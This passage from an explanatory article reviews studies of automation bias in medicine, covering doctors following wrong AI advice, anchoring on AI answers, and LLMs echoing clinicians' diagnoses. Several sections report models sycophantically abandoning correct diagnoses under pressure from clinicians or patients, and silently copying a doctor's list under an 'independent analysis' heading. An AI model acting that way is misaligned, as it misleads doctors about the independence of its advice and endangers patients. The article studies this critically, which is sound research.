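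*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a similar loss in treatment decisions. When the AI was wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time alone and 50% of the time with its advice. With the AI, they treated 55% of the patients who did not need treatment, compared with 40% when working alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did far worse. The 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

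| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures again compare right advice with wrong advice, so the 60-point drop in the top row includes mammograms that an inexperienced radiologist would have misjudged even without the AI. But experience clearly matters, because the three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, while the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced when the suggestions were wrong.

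Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* also reports that experienced primary care doctors resisted an AI's mistakes better than medical students did when both groups received its explanations. Xu, one of the researchers, suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, whereas beginners may treat it as part of the evidence.

### Wrong advice from a colleague

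Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a colleague misleads doctors in the same way. If they are right, Qazi's trial is evidence about bad advice in general, and "automation bias" is a misleading name for what happened. A triage note misled the breathless man's doctor without any AI involved.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) had already tested something close to this. The researchers gave doctors chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the doctors significantly less accurate whichever label it carried, which supports the objection.

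The team's own account, *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, also notes that doctors often ask a colleague only after looking at the case themselves, and the two then discuss it. An automated system may be harder to question, so a doctor might just look for findings that confirm its answer. This was written before ChatGPT, and a doctor can now argue with an LLM too, although that helps only if the model responds sensibly.

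Wrong advice is still just as harmful to the patient, but the objection changes the standard for judging AI, because a hospital that turns off the software will still have colleagues who are sometimes wrong. The comparison depends on how often each source is wrong, how often doctors hear from it and whether its errors repeat. A senior doctor's mistaken belief about clots affects one ward, but the same error in a model could affect every hospital that uses it.

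### Sixty patients and little learning

Doctors might learn to distrust an AI after seeing it fail repeatedly. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments on treatment rather than diagnosis, with 223 doctors in total. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

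The classification was worthless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug did nothing. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the recovery rates as the right answer, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

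| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked. In the first experiment, neither their general attitude to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability made a significant difference.

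The errors in the labels were hard to detect. In the first experiment, an average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the other 30. At the true recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group would recover and 14 in the second. The label would therefore look correct, but only because the doctor had given the drug to more of the labelled patients. To discover the error, the doctor had to compare the two groups' recovery rates among treated patients only. The triage label in the veterans' records may also have seemed right partly because doctors looked for clots less often in the labelled patients.

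Vinas and colleagues warn against applying these results directly to clinical practice. The doctors knew nothing about each patient except the label, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. They were volunteers from an online survey platform who said they were doctors. The experiments had no comparison group that saw the same labels from a human source. An earlier version with members of the public, which did not explicitly attribute the labels to AI, had produced the same pattern. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection therefore applies here too, because people seem to trust a classification regardless of its source.

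### The arithmetic of reliance

Experiments that plant errors in an AI's advice show that wrong advice can make diagnoses worse, but an AI that is usually right also corrects doctors' mistakes. To compare these effects, researchers need to know what each doctor thought before seeing the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded this for 46 doctors from 21 countries who worked in dermatology.

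Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin diseases, mostly on diagnosis and treatment. Together the doctors made 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an LLM system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could keep or change their own. The researchers did not tell the doctors in advance that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

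The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, a net gain of 87. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved and one got worse.

The published totals also show how often the doctors and CORA were right on the same question.

| Doctor's first answer | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 473 | 48 |
| Wrong | 171 | 44 |

If the doctor and the AI are both right, the doctor has no reason to change the diagnosis, and if both are wrong, following the AI can't help. Advice should therefore affect accuracy only when exactly one of them is right. Two rates describe how doctors behave in those cases.

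Relative AI reliance is how often doctors switched to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. In this study, they switched in 110 of 171 such cases (64.3%).

Doctors kept the right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. This share, 64.6% here, is called relative self-reliance.

Both rates would be 100% for a doctor who always recognised the better answer. Each switch to a right answer adds one correct case, and each surrender to a wrong one removes one, so the change in accuracy is:

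**gain = (share of cases with doctor wrong and AI right × relative AI reliance) − (share with doctor right and AI wrong × (1 − relative self-reliance))**

For CORA, the first share is 171 of 736 (23.2%) and the second is 48 of 736 (6.5%). The gain is (23.2 × 0.643) − (6.5 × 0.354) = 14.9 − 2.3, or about 12.6 percentage points.

The formula's result is 0.8 points higher than the doctors' actual gain. The formula includes only the 17 answers lost when a doctor was right, CORA was wrong and the doctor switched to CORA's answer. The doctors lost 23 right answers in all, including six that CORA had also given. They may have misread a citation in those six cases or changed their minds for some other reason. Six answers out of 736 is 0.8 points, which accounts for the whole gap.

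The formula can also show what would have happened if the doctors had treated the same advice differently.

| How doctors treat CORA's answers | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them all | 0% | 100% | 70.8% |
| As in the study | 64.3% | 64.6% | 83.4% |
| Copy them all | 100% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Always recognise the better answer | 100% | 100% | 94.0% |

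The doctors did use some judgment. They gave up their own answer in 64% of the cases where CORA was right and they were wrong, but in only 35% of the cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. They still would have scored higher by copying CORA every time, because CORA was right far more often when the two disagreed. By keeping their own answers, the doctors missed 61 corrections and preserved only 31 right answers.

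If the AI were less accurate, copying it would be a bad strategy, and even relying on it as much as the doctors did could do harm. If their reliance rates stayed the same and the AI's errors were unrelated to theirs, an AI that was right 90% of the time would raise their accuracy by about 14 points, while one that was right half the time would lower it by about 3. The AI would have to be right in roughly 57% of cases to break even. Doctors might rely less on a system that is so often wrong, but the experiments by Vinas and colleagues give little reason to expect that they would notice quickly.

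Chanda and colleagues had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so a second look could explain some of the improvement, as in Li's study. But all 110 corrections came from the 171 cases in which CORA was right, which is some evidence against this. In the 44 cases where CORA was wrong as well, no doctor found the right answer at the second attempt. Those questions were probably harder, and wrong advice may have discouraged further thought, but a second look alone doesn't seem to have achieved much.

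The study may also understate CORA's error rate. The researchers used only questions for which the system had rated the relevant text it found as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set. It might well have been wrong more often on the rest.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Citations should let a doctor check the AI's answer against its source. In the CORA study, they helped when the AI was right. Doctors who had started with a wrong answer switched to CORA's correct one in 93 of 121 cases (77%) when they thought at least one cited passage supported it, compared with 17 of 50 (34%) when they thought none did.

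When CORA was wrong, doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they saw no support for CORA's answer. If they thought a passage supported CORA's answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 cases (35%).

This could happen to the breathless man's doctor. An LLM might answer "worsening heart failure" and cite a guideline that lists breathlessness as a typical symptom. The passage accurately describes heart failure, but it does nothing to rule out a clot. Chanda and colleagues think such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes a wrong answer look verifiable.

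Still, trusting CORA when its citation appeared to support its answer was reasonable on average. In 144 such cases, the doctor and CORA disagreed and one of them was right. CORA was right in 121 of these cases. In the other 23, trusting it would have meant replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

The sample of 23 cases is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%. More importantly, the study didn't assign good and bad citations at random. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor already convinced by the answer may have been more willing to call a passage supportive. Chanda and colleagues told them to judge the passages separately from the answer, but people may not be able to do that reliably. Doctors may also have been less confident on the questions where a wrong answer looked well supported. Testing whether the citations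 themselves weaken doctors' resistance would require attaching different citations to the same wrong answer.

### Rare harm in lung pathology

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more reassuring result. Eight pathologists, who diagnose disease by examining tissue, assessed 658 cases of known or suspected lung tumours, once with an AI model's prediction and once without. The model analyses images of tissue and is not an LLM. The two sessions were at least four weeks apart, and a random draw decided which pathologists had the AI first.

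Pathologists who were right without AI adopted a wrong AI prediction in only 12 of 5,264 pairs of readings (0.23%). Across all the pairs, their accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it. In the CORA study, doctors gave way to wrong advice in 2.3% of all decisions, about ten times as often.

The pathologists had few chances to be misled, because the model was wrong in only 120 readings. In 86 of those, the pathologist was also wrong without AI. In the other 34, the pathologist was right without AI and stayed right with it in 22 (65%). That rate is almost exactly the same as in the CORA study, so the result does not show that these pathologists were better at resisting wrong advice.

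| Right answers lost to wrong advice, as a share of | CORA | Lung pathology |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 17 of 736 (2.3%) | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) |
| Decisions where the AI was wrong | 17 of 92 (18%) | 12 of 120 (10%) |
| Decisions where the AI was wrong and the doctor right | 17 of 48 (35%) | 12 of 34 (35%) |

The top row is the most useful for a hospital that wants to know how many new errors to expect from this model on these tasks. The bottom row shows how well doctors stick to their own correct answers. If the model became less accurate, perhaps because a laboratory changed how it stains slides, the top figure would rise even if the pathologists behaved as before.

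In the same trial, when the model was wrong, the pathologists' final diagnosis matched its prediction 78% of the time. But in 81 of those 93 readings they had also been wrong without AI, so in those 81 the model can't have changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

The denominator also matters in other studies. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. They report automation bias in 7% of cases, in line with the 6% to 11% in earlier research. The 7% is 38 harmful changes out of all 560 estimates with AI, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't measure how often experts follow wrong advice.

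The two figures of 65% agree partly by luck. The eight pathologists all saw the same predictions, so the 120 readings with a wrong prediction come from only 15 cases, and the 34 that count toward the 65% come from 15 at most. The sessions were also weeks apart, and some pathologists might have changed their diagnosis in between without any advice. Doctors in both studies could plausibly have kept anywhere from half to nearly four fifths of their right answers.

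Both studies also suggest that experiments with planted errors may overstate the harm from an AI's natural errors. Working alone, the pathologists were right in 83% of all readings but in only 28% of those where the model was wrong, presumably because the same tissue is difficult for both. The doctors in the CORA study were right at first in 71% of all decisions and in 52% of those where CORA was wrong. When researchers plant an error in a case that most doctors can solve, they create a situation that is less common in practice, where many doctors would have been right without the AI.

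The same model can be much less reliable on another task. In a separate test on new patients at one hospital, it predicted that cancer had spread to the lymph nodes in 95 of 300 cases where the cancer had not spread there. With that many false alarms, the top row of the table would be a poor guide.

AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians who work with a highly reliable system may become less vigilant over time and miss the few errors it makes. The pathologists in Guo's trial kept 65% of their right answers in a short experiment where they knew researchers were observing them. After a year of working with predictions that are right 98% of the time, they might check less carefully.

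## Does a second opinion remove anchoring, or does the AI anchor on the doctor?

A hospital that gives its doctors an AI system must decide whether the doctor or the AI answers first, and both orders carry a risk. If the AI's answer, "worsening heart failure", is already on the screen when the breathless man's doctor opens the file, the doctor may anchor on it just as on the triage line. The hospital could instead ask the doctor to record a diagnosis first. But if the doctor then pastes that diagnosis into the chat with the case, the AI may anchor on it and return "heart failure" with a list of supporting findings. The doctor would take this for a second opinion, even though the AI partly copied it from the doctor's own diagnosis.

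### Both orders in one trial

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders directly in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They recruited 70 American doctors (39 residents and 31 attendings), nearly all of them in internal medicine. The doctors had an hour for the six vignettes from Goh's diagnostic trial, and their answers were scored the same way as in that trial.

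They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had given detailed instructions, rather than the ordinary chatbot. It had to analyse the case independently, list its diagnoses beside the doctor's, point out where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. The doctor could then discuss the case with it.

In the first-opinion group, 27 doctors pasted the vignette into the AI and read its analysis before answering. In the second-opinion group, 43 doctors answered first, using sources such as UpToDate. They then gave the AI the vignette and their answers, read its reply, and kept or revised what they had written.

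| | Average score | Points above usual resources (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual resources only | 75% | |
| AI second opinion | 82% | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first opinion | 85% | 9.9 (4.7 to 15) |

The two orders did not differ significantly. With the AI going first, the estimate was 3.0 points better, with an interval from 1.7 points worse to 7.6 points better. Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points.

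The first-opinion group did score 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the "clinically actionable" part of the score. This part is worth only 4 of the 19 points, so the lead adds less than 2 percentage points to the total score. The order could therefore matter for these decisions without clearly affecting the overall result. However, this was one of several secondary outcomes, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero.

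The second opinion also improved these decisions. After doctors read the AI's reply, their actionable scores rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Eleven of the 12 losses were a single point, while 13 of the gains were three or four points. The number of perfect scores rose from 61 to 88.

The trial had no separate group without AI, so the 75% baseline comes from the second-opinion group's own first answers. Some of that group's 6.8-point gain may therefore come from looking at the cases again rather than from the AI's advice. The first-opinion doctors never worked without AI, so their 9.9-point gain is measured against the other group's answers. It includes no second look, but it does include any difference between the two groups. The baseline itself is plausible, since doctors without an LLM had a median of 74% on the same cases in Goh's trial.

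The paper also gives three figures for the AI working alone: 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. The earlier preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, gives 90% too. Perhaps the 90% is the rounded median, in which case the abstract compares a median with averages. All three figures are at least as high as either group's score, and the researchers found no significant difference between the AI and the doctors who used it.

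Doctors in Goh's trial gained only about 2 points from GPT-4. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the larger benefit, and it may well have helped. But their doctors also had more practice with chatbots (8% had never used one, compared with 32% in the earlier study). Everyone also had to paste in the whole case, which removed much of the prompting problem that Goh's team suspected.

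The first-opinion group's higher actionable scores don't show that these doctors avoided anchoring on the AI. The AI did very well on these six cases, so a doctor who stayed close to its answer would have scored well too.

### The doctor's three diagnoses come back

The researcher running the sessions noticed that the AI seemed to repeat what doctors in the second-opinion group had written, even though its instructions were to complete its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input". Everett and colleagues checked for this after the trial.

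The researchers randomly drew 29 encounters from each group, all on the same two vignettes. Each doctor in the second-opinion group had listed three possible diagnoses. The researchers compared these lists with the AI's supposedly independent analysis from both groups. The AI had seen the doctor's list in the second-opinion group but only the vignette in the other. GPT-4o judged whether each of the doctor's diagnoses also appeared in the AI's output.

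| All of the doctor's items appeared in the AI's output | AI had seen the doctor's answers | AI had not seen them |
|---|---|---|
| Three diagnoses | 48% | 3% |
| Recommended next steps | 52% | 24% |

Both columns use the same doctors' lists, so the gap can't be due to one group of doctors being better or more conventional than the other. A gap of 14 encounters against one is also unlikely to be due to chance.

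Other explanations could account for part of it. An AI that has read "decompensated heart failure" will tend to repeat that phrase, while an AI that hasn't might write "cardiogenic pulmonary oedema", and GPT-4o may have missed some matches where the wording differed. The measure is also all-or-nothing, so two shared diagnoses out of three count the same as none. The 3% therefore doesn't mean that the AI and the doctors usually disagreed.

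Overlap also doesn't show that the AI's advice got worse. The AI listed five diagnoses, so it could include all three of the doctor's and still have room for two others. If the doctor suggested heart failure, pneumonia and bronchitis for the breathless man, an AI list that repeated all three and added a clot would count as complete overlap but still be useful. Everett and colleagues did not report how often the right diagnosis dropped off the list.

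Much of the same team later repeated the comparison on a larger scale. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, took 67 of the doctors' submissions, covering more than the two vignettes, and ran GPT-4o 20 times on each, with and without the doctor's answers. At least three of the AI's diagnoses matched the doctor's in 8.3% of runs without those answers and 79.4% with them. Chance and an odd choice of vignettes are no longer good explanations for the overlap. At least for this model, the AI's list depends heavily on the doctor's, even when it is instructed not to copy.

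### Doctors who see an answer first

Doctors can also anchor on a diagnosis they are given first, whether or not it comes from an AI. *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* reports a simulator trial in which some doctors received a wrong diagnosis of pulmonary embolism beforehand. Fifteen of these 23 doctors reached the right diagnosis, compared with 20 of the 21 who received none. Six of the eight who failed answered pulmonary embolism. The researchers stopped the trial early because the difference was already clear. Early stopping tends to exaggerate an effect, but the 30-point gap is large enough that some exaggeration would not erase it. Everett and colleagues cite radiology studies that found anchoring when readers saw the AI's assessment before making their own.

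In an experiment, Rosbach and colleagues measured how much an AI's prediction shifted experts' estimates of tumour-cell percentages. They modelled each estimate made with AI as a weighted average of the same expert's earlier estimate and the AI's prediction. The earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44.

Suppose an expert first estimates 20% and then sees a prediction of 40%. With these weights, the new estimate would be around 30%. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, so if the true figure is 20%, the AI has turned a correct decision about the test into a wrong one. The experiment's 38 harmful changes were of this kind. In another 29 cases, the AI's prediction moved an expert from the wrong side of the threshold to the right one.

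A weight of 0.44 is not in itself a bias, because averaging two independent estimates is sensible when they are about equally good. The experts' average error fell with AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. Some of the 0.44 may not reflect the AI's influence. An expert who ignored the prediction but looked at the image again could move closer to an accurate prediction just by moving closer to the truth. The better evidence for anchoring is that inaccurate predictions also shifted the experts' estimates, although less than accurate ones did.

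The experts worked under a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The weight they gave the AI rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. There were 19 harmful changes in each condition, but the average error in those cases grew from 19 to 28 percentage points with the countdown. Hurried experts seem to have followed the AI further when it was wrong. A busy emergency department would presumably have a similar effect, though the pressure there comes from waiting patients.

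### Answering first is weak protection

If seeing the AI's answer first causes the problem, recording your own answer beforehand should help. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this with heart sounds in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). Their 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before listening. The other half listened, recorded their answer and confidence, and then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

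The researchers told the participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but had arranged for it to get worse. It was right in 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and in none of the last ten. The participants' accuracy also fell, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Who answered first made no significant difference over the whole experiment.

In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, participants who had answered first scored lower than those who had not (52.1% against 64.6%), the opposite of what Schlicker and colleagues had predicted. A rough calculation from the published spread of scores gives a range from about 2 points better to 27 points worse, so the difference may well be due to chance. But the trial does not support the idea that committing to an answer first protects it from wrong advice.

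The AI in this experiment didn't react to the participants' answers, so echoing can't explain the result. Falling confidence may explain some of it. In the group that answered first, confidence fell over the four blocks even though accuracy before the advice did not, and it fell sooner than trust in the AI. When a system advertised as 96% accurate keeps contradicting people, they may conclude that they can't hear a murmur rather than that the system is wrong. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable.

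The dermatologists in the CORA study had also answered before seeing CORA's advice, and they still gave up about a third of their right answers when that advice was wrong. With an initial answer on record, researchers can see what the advice changed, but the advice can still sway the doctor.

### A list of possibilities instead of an answer

A computer can suggest diagnoses first without giving the doctor a single answer to anchor on. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) showed family doctors a long list of diagnoses before the doctors had asked the patient anything. They reasoned that doctors form their first ideas within seconds and then collect information to test them, so suggestions made at the end come too late.

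In their trial, 297 GPs in England diagnosed nine simulated patients online, requesting whatever information they wanted. Each patient had a disease that was easy to mistake for a more common one, such as a pulmonary embolism that resembled a chest infection. A control group worked alone. The early group saw a list of possible diagnoses based only on the patient's age, sex, history and main complaint, and had to keep it on the screen for at least 20 seconds. The late group first gave a diagnosis and then saw which possibilities their questions had not yet ruled out.

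| | Correct diagnoses | Odds of a correct diagnosis compared with control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 63% | |
| Early list | 69% | 1.31 (1.03 to 1.66) |
| Late list | 65% | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37) |

The early list helped, while the late one did not clearly help. However, their intervals overlap a good deal, and the trial includes no direct comparison of the two.

Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues later tested the lists in more realistic consultations in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (2017). Each of 34 GPs in London saw actors playing patients, first six without the lists and then six with them. The GPs diagnosed 49.5% correctly without the lists and 58.3% with them. Practice is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because accuracy didn't improve significantly from patient to patient within either session. The researchers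 also mention a Greek trial with a similar benefit.

These results support letting the computer go first only when it gives an unranked list of diagnoses. The lists in the 2014 trial contained 17 diagnoses on average, in random order, so a GP had no suggested answer to copy and still had to work out which was right. An LLM that opens with "most likely worsening heart failure" gives the GP an answer to copy. The lists are more like the checklist of 25 diagnoses from the research on training, which helped where a warning about fast thinking did not. Because the lists always included the right diagnosis, the trial didn't test what happens when it is missing.

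Even a list of suggested diagnoses can bias doctors toward their first idea. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) tried to explain why such lists work. They expected the suggestions to make family doctors less sure of their first idea, but found no consistent effect of this kind in two experiments with 194 and 248 doctors. In the second experiment, doctors with a list rated neutral information as more supportive of their first diagnosis than doctors without one did.

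The researchers suspected that doctors were scanning the list for their own diagnosis and feeling reassured when they found it. So they recruited new doctors and removed the most likely diagnosis from the list.

| | Doctors who changed their first diagnosis |
|---|---|
| No list | 18.0% |
| List that included their diagnosis | 9.4% |
| List without their diagnosis | 18.9% |

Doctors changed their minds about half as often when the list included their own diagnosis. This is the clearest sign in these studies that seeing their own answer in the advice discourages doctors from thinking further.

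The comparison has a flaw, though. The doctors whose list included their diagnosis were always on their second case, while the other two groups were on their first. All the extra information in that first case had been neutral, so these doctors may have learned that asking more questions would not change anything. The experiment also doesn't show that anyone was wrong to keep the first diagnosis, because the extra information did not point to a different one. I would treat the halving as a plausible warning rather than a measured effect.

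### What models do with a doctor's mistake

To reassure a doctor wrongly, an AI has to repeat a wrong answer it would not have given by itself. Lopez and colleagues tested how often this happens, using 61 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026. They ran eight models in 21 configurations, 20 times per case. Each model diagnosed the case alone, then with a good list of diagnoses from a clinician, then with the same list after the researchers deleted the right diagnosis and replaced the next steps with poor ones. The instructions again told the model not to mimic the clinician.

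When given the flawed list, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked alone. The drop was significant in 14 of the 21 configurations, and its size varied greatly.

| Model | Change in accuracy with the flawed list |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 points |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | −17.2 points |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | −10.4 points |
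| GPT-5 with more reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.7 to +0.2 points |

Models that reason at length before answering were mostly harder to mislead, though more reasoning made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o, from 2024, did worst. Everett's trial, run from December 2024 to January 2025, also used a model that is now old, so its 48% probably overstates how much a good current model would copy. Gemini 3 Pro's answers still moved towards the clinician's list, but its accuracy hardly changed.

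The flawed list is a fairly mild test, because it only leaves out the right diagnosis and gives no arguments for a wrong one. It is also realistic, because in 25 of the 92 submissions from Everett's trial, the doctor had missed both the right diagnosis and the steps needed to find it.

With the good list, the models' accuracy rose by 20.4 points on average. This gain doesn't necessarily outweigh the harm, because the list contained the right diagnosis. The AI improved most where the doctor already had the answer. If the breathless man's doctor writes "heart failure or pulmonary embolism" and the AI lists both, the AI's score goes up but the doctor learns little. The doctor could still benefit if the AI moved pulmonary embolism to the top of the list, and the models did rank the right diagnosis first more often with the good list.

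Lopez and colleagues also had a clinician argue with the models. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis when a model had chosen the wrong one, and for a plausible alternative when the model had been right.

| Model | Gave up a wrong diagnosis for the right one | Gave up the right diagnosis for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
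| GPT-5 with more reasoning | 26% to 28% | 6% to 7% |
| Qwen3 80B with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o agreed with almost anyone, so its agreement carried no information. More reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to argue out of a right answer, but also much harder to correct. It did get better at telling the two cases apart, yielding to the right argument about four times as often as to the wrong one. Qwen3 rarely changed its answer in either case. A model that resists persuasion is better for a doctor who wants an independent opinion, but it would frustrate a doctor who has noticed something the model missed.

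### Sycophancy and silent copying

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Everett and colleagues attribute it to a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. People often like answers that agree with them, so a model can get high ratings by agreeing even when it would be more accurate to object.

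One result from Lopez's experiments looks very much like deference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned the right diagnosis in 43% of cases when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong one, and in 74% when the clinician simply asserted the wrong one. A model that weighed arguments would change its answer more often when given reasons, as GPT-5 did. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may have treated a bare statement as an authoritative judgment, but they could not establish the mechanism.

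They also distinguish sycophancy from copying the doctor's diagnoses into a list. A doctor can recognize and discount open agreement, such as "you're right, this is heart failure", but can't see the copying when a chatbot puts the doctor's diagnoses in a list headed "independent analysis". This hidden copying may be closer to anchoring than to flattery. An experiment could distinguish the two by placing the same wrong diagnosis sometimes in the doctor's message and sometimes in an old note by somebody else. A purely sycophantic model would follow the message more than the note.

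Measuring either tendency takes care because a model can also be wrong for unrelated reasons. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) uses an automated judge only on answers already known to be incorrect, to check whether their medical content, ignoring polite phrases, matches the user's false claim. This excludes unrelated mistakes, but if the false claim is a tempting one, the model might have made the same error without it. Lopez and colleagues accounted for this by also running each model without the clinician's input and subtracting the result.

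Patients, like doctors, can anchor a model. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), researchers put models through three rounds of pressure from a patient with a mistaken belief about the illness. The models switched their leading diagnosis to the patient's belief in 23.2% of conversations overall, and in 32.1% when that belief was close to the right diagnosis. Sometimes they switched to a different diagnosis instead. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted a close but wrong belief in only 15.7% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%, so counting only how often it agreed with the patient would miss most of the changes.

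The patient's biases, more than the conversation itself, seem to lower the AI's accuracy. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* compared six models on 1,273 exam cases. Their accuracy in an ordinary conversation was within 6 points of their accuracy on a single question, but it fell markedly when the simulated patient showed cognitive biases. The breathless man may well believe that it is "the heart again", so he could mislead the AI before the doctor types anything.

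### Why an echo corrects so few errors

An AI that echoes the doctor loses far more of its usefulness than of its accuracy, so an average loss of 5 points in accuracy is worse than it sounds. As an invented example, suppose a hospital sees 100 breathless patients who have either a clot or heart failure. Doctors alone diagnose 70 of them correctly. An AI that sees only the patient's data diagnoses 80 correctly, and its errors are unrelated to the doctors'. Now suppose the AI sees the doctor's diagnosis first and goes along with it in half of the cases where it would have disagreed.

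| Per 100 patients | AI has not seen the doctor's answer | AI gives way in half of the disagreements | AI always repeats the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 80 | 75 | 70 |
| Doctor's errors that the AI disputes | 24 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Doctor's right answers that the AI disputes | 14 of 70 | 7 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
| AI agrees with the doctor | 62 | 81 | 100 |
| Share of agreements in which both are right | 90% | 78% | 70% |

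In the middle column, the AI is still right about 75 patients, only 5 fewer than before. But it now disputes half as many of the doctor's errors, and catching those errors is the purpose of a second opinion. If doctors responded to disagreement as they did in the CORA study, the gain in their accuracy would fall from about 10 points to about 5. An AI that echoes the doctor also disputes fewer right answers, so it gives the doctor less bad advice. That would be an advantage if the AI's advice did more harm than good, but a hospital would do better not to use such a system.

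The last two rows concern confidence. When the AI hasn't seen the doctor's answer, its agreement is good evidence, and a doctor who hears "heart failure" from it can reasonably go from 70% sure to 90%. With the partial echo, the AI agrees more often, but its agreement is weaker evidence and should raise the doctor's confidence only to 78%. A doctor who doesn't know about the echo will feel 90% sure in both cases, and the AI will seem to confirm a wrong diagnosis for 18 patients instead of 6. With a complete echo, the AI's agreement adds no evidence, so the doctor should stay at 70%.

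The underlying mistake is to count the doctor's opinion twice. An AI can reasonably take the doctor's view into account, because doctors are usually right and may have noticed something that isn't in the file. But the AI's answer is then partly based on that view, so the doctor can't treat it as an independent opinion.

Everett's survey suggests that doctors don't make this correction. Of the doctors in the second-opinion group, 97% agreed that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of possible diagnoses. In about half of the sampled encounters from that group, the AI had listed all three of the doctor's own diagnoses. The survey asked about the session as a whole, so it can't show whether confidence rose most in those encounters. Some of the added confidence was justified, since the doctors' scores had improved.

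### Hiding the doctor's answer from the AI

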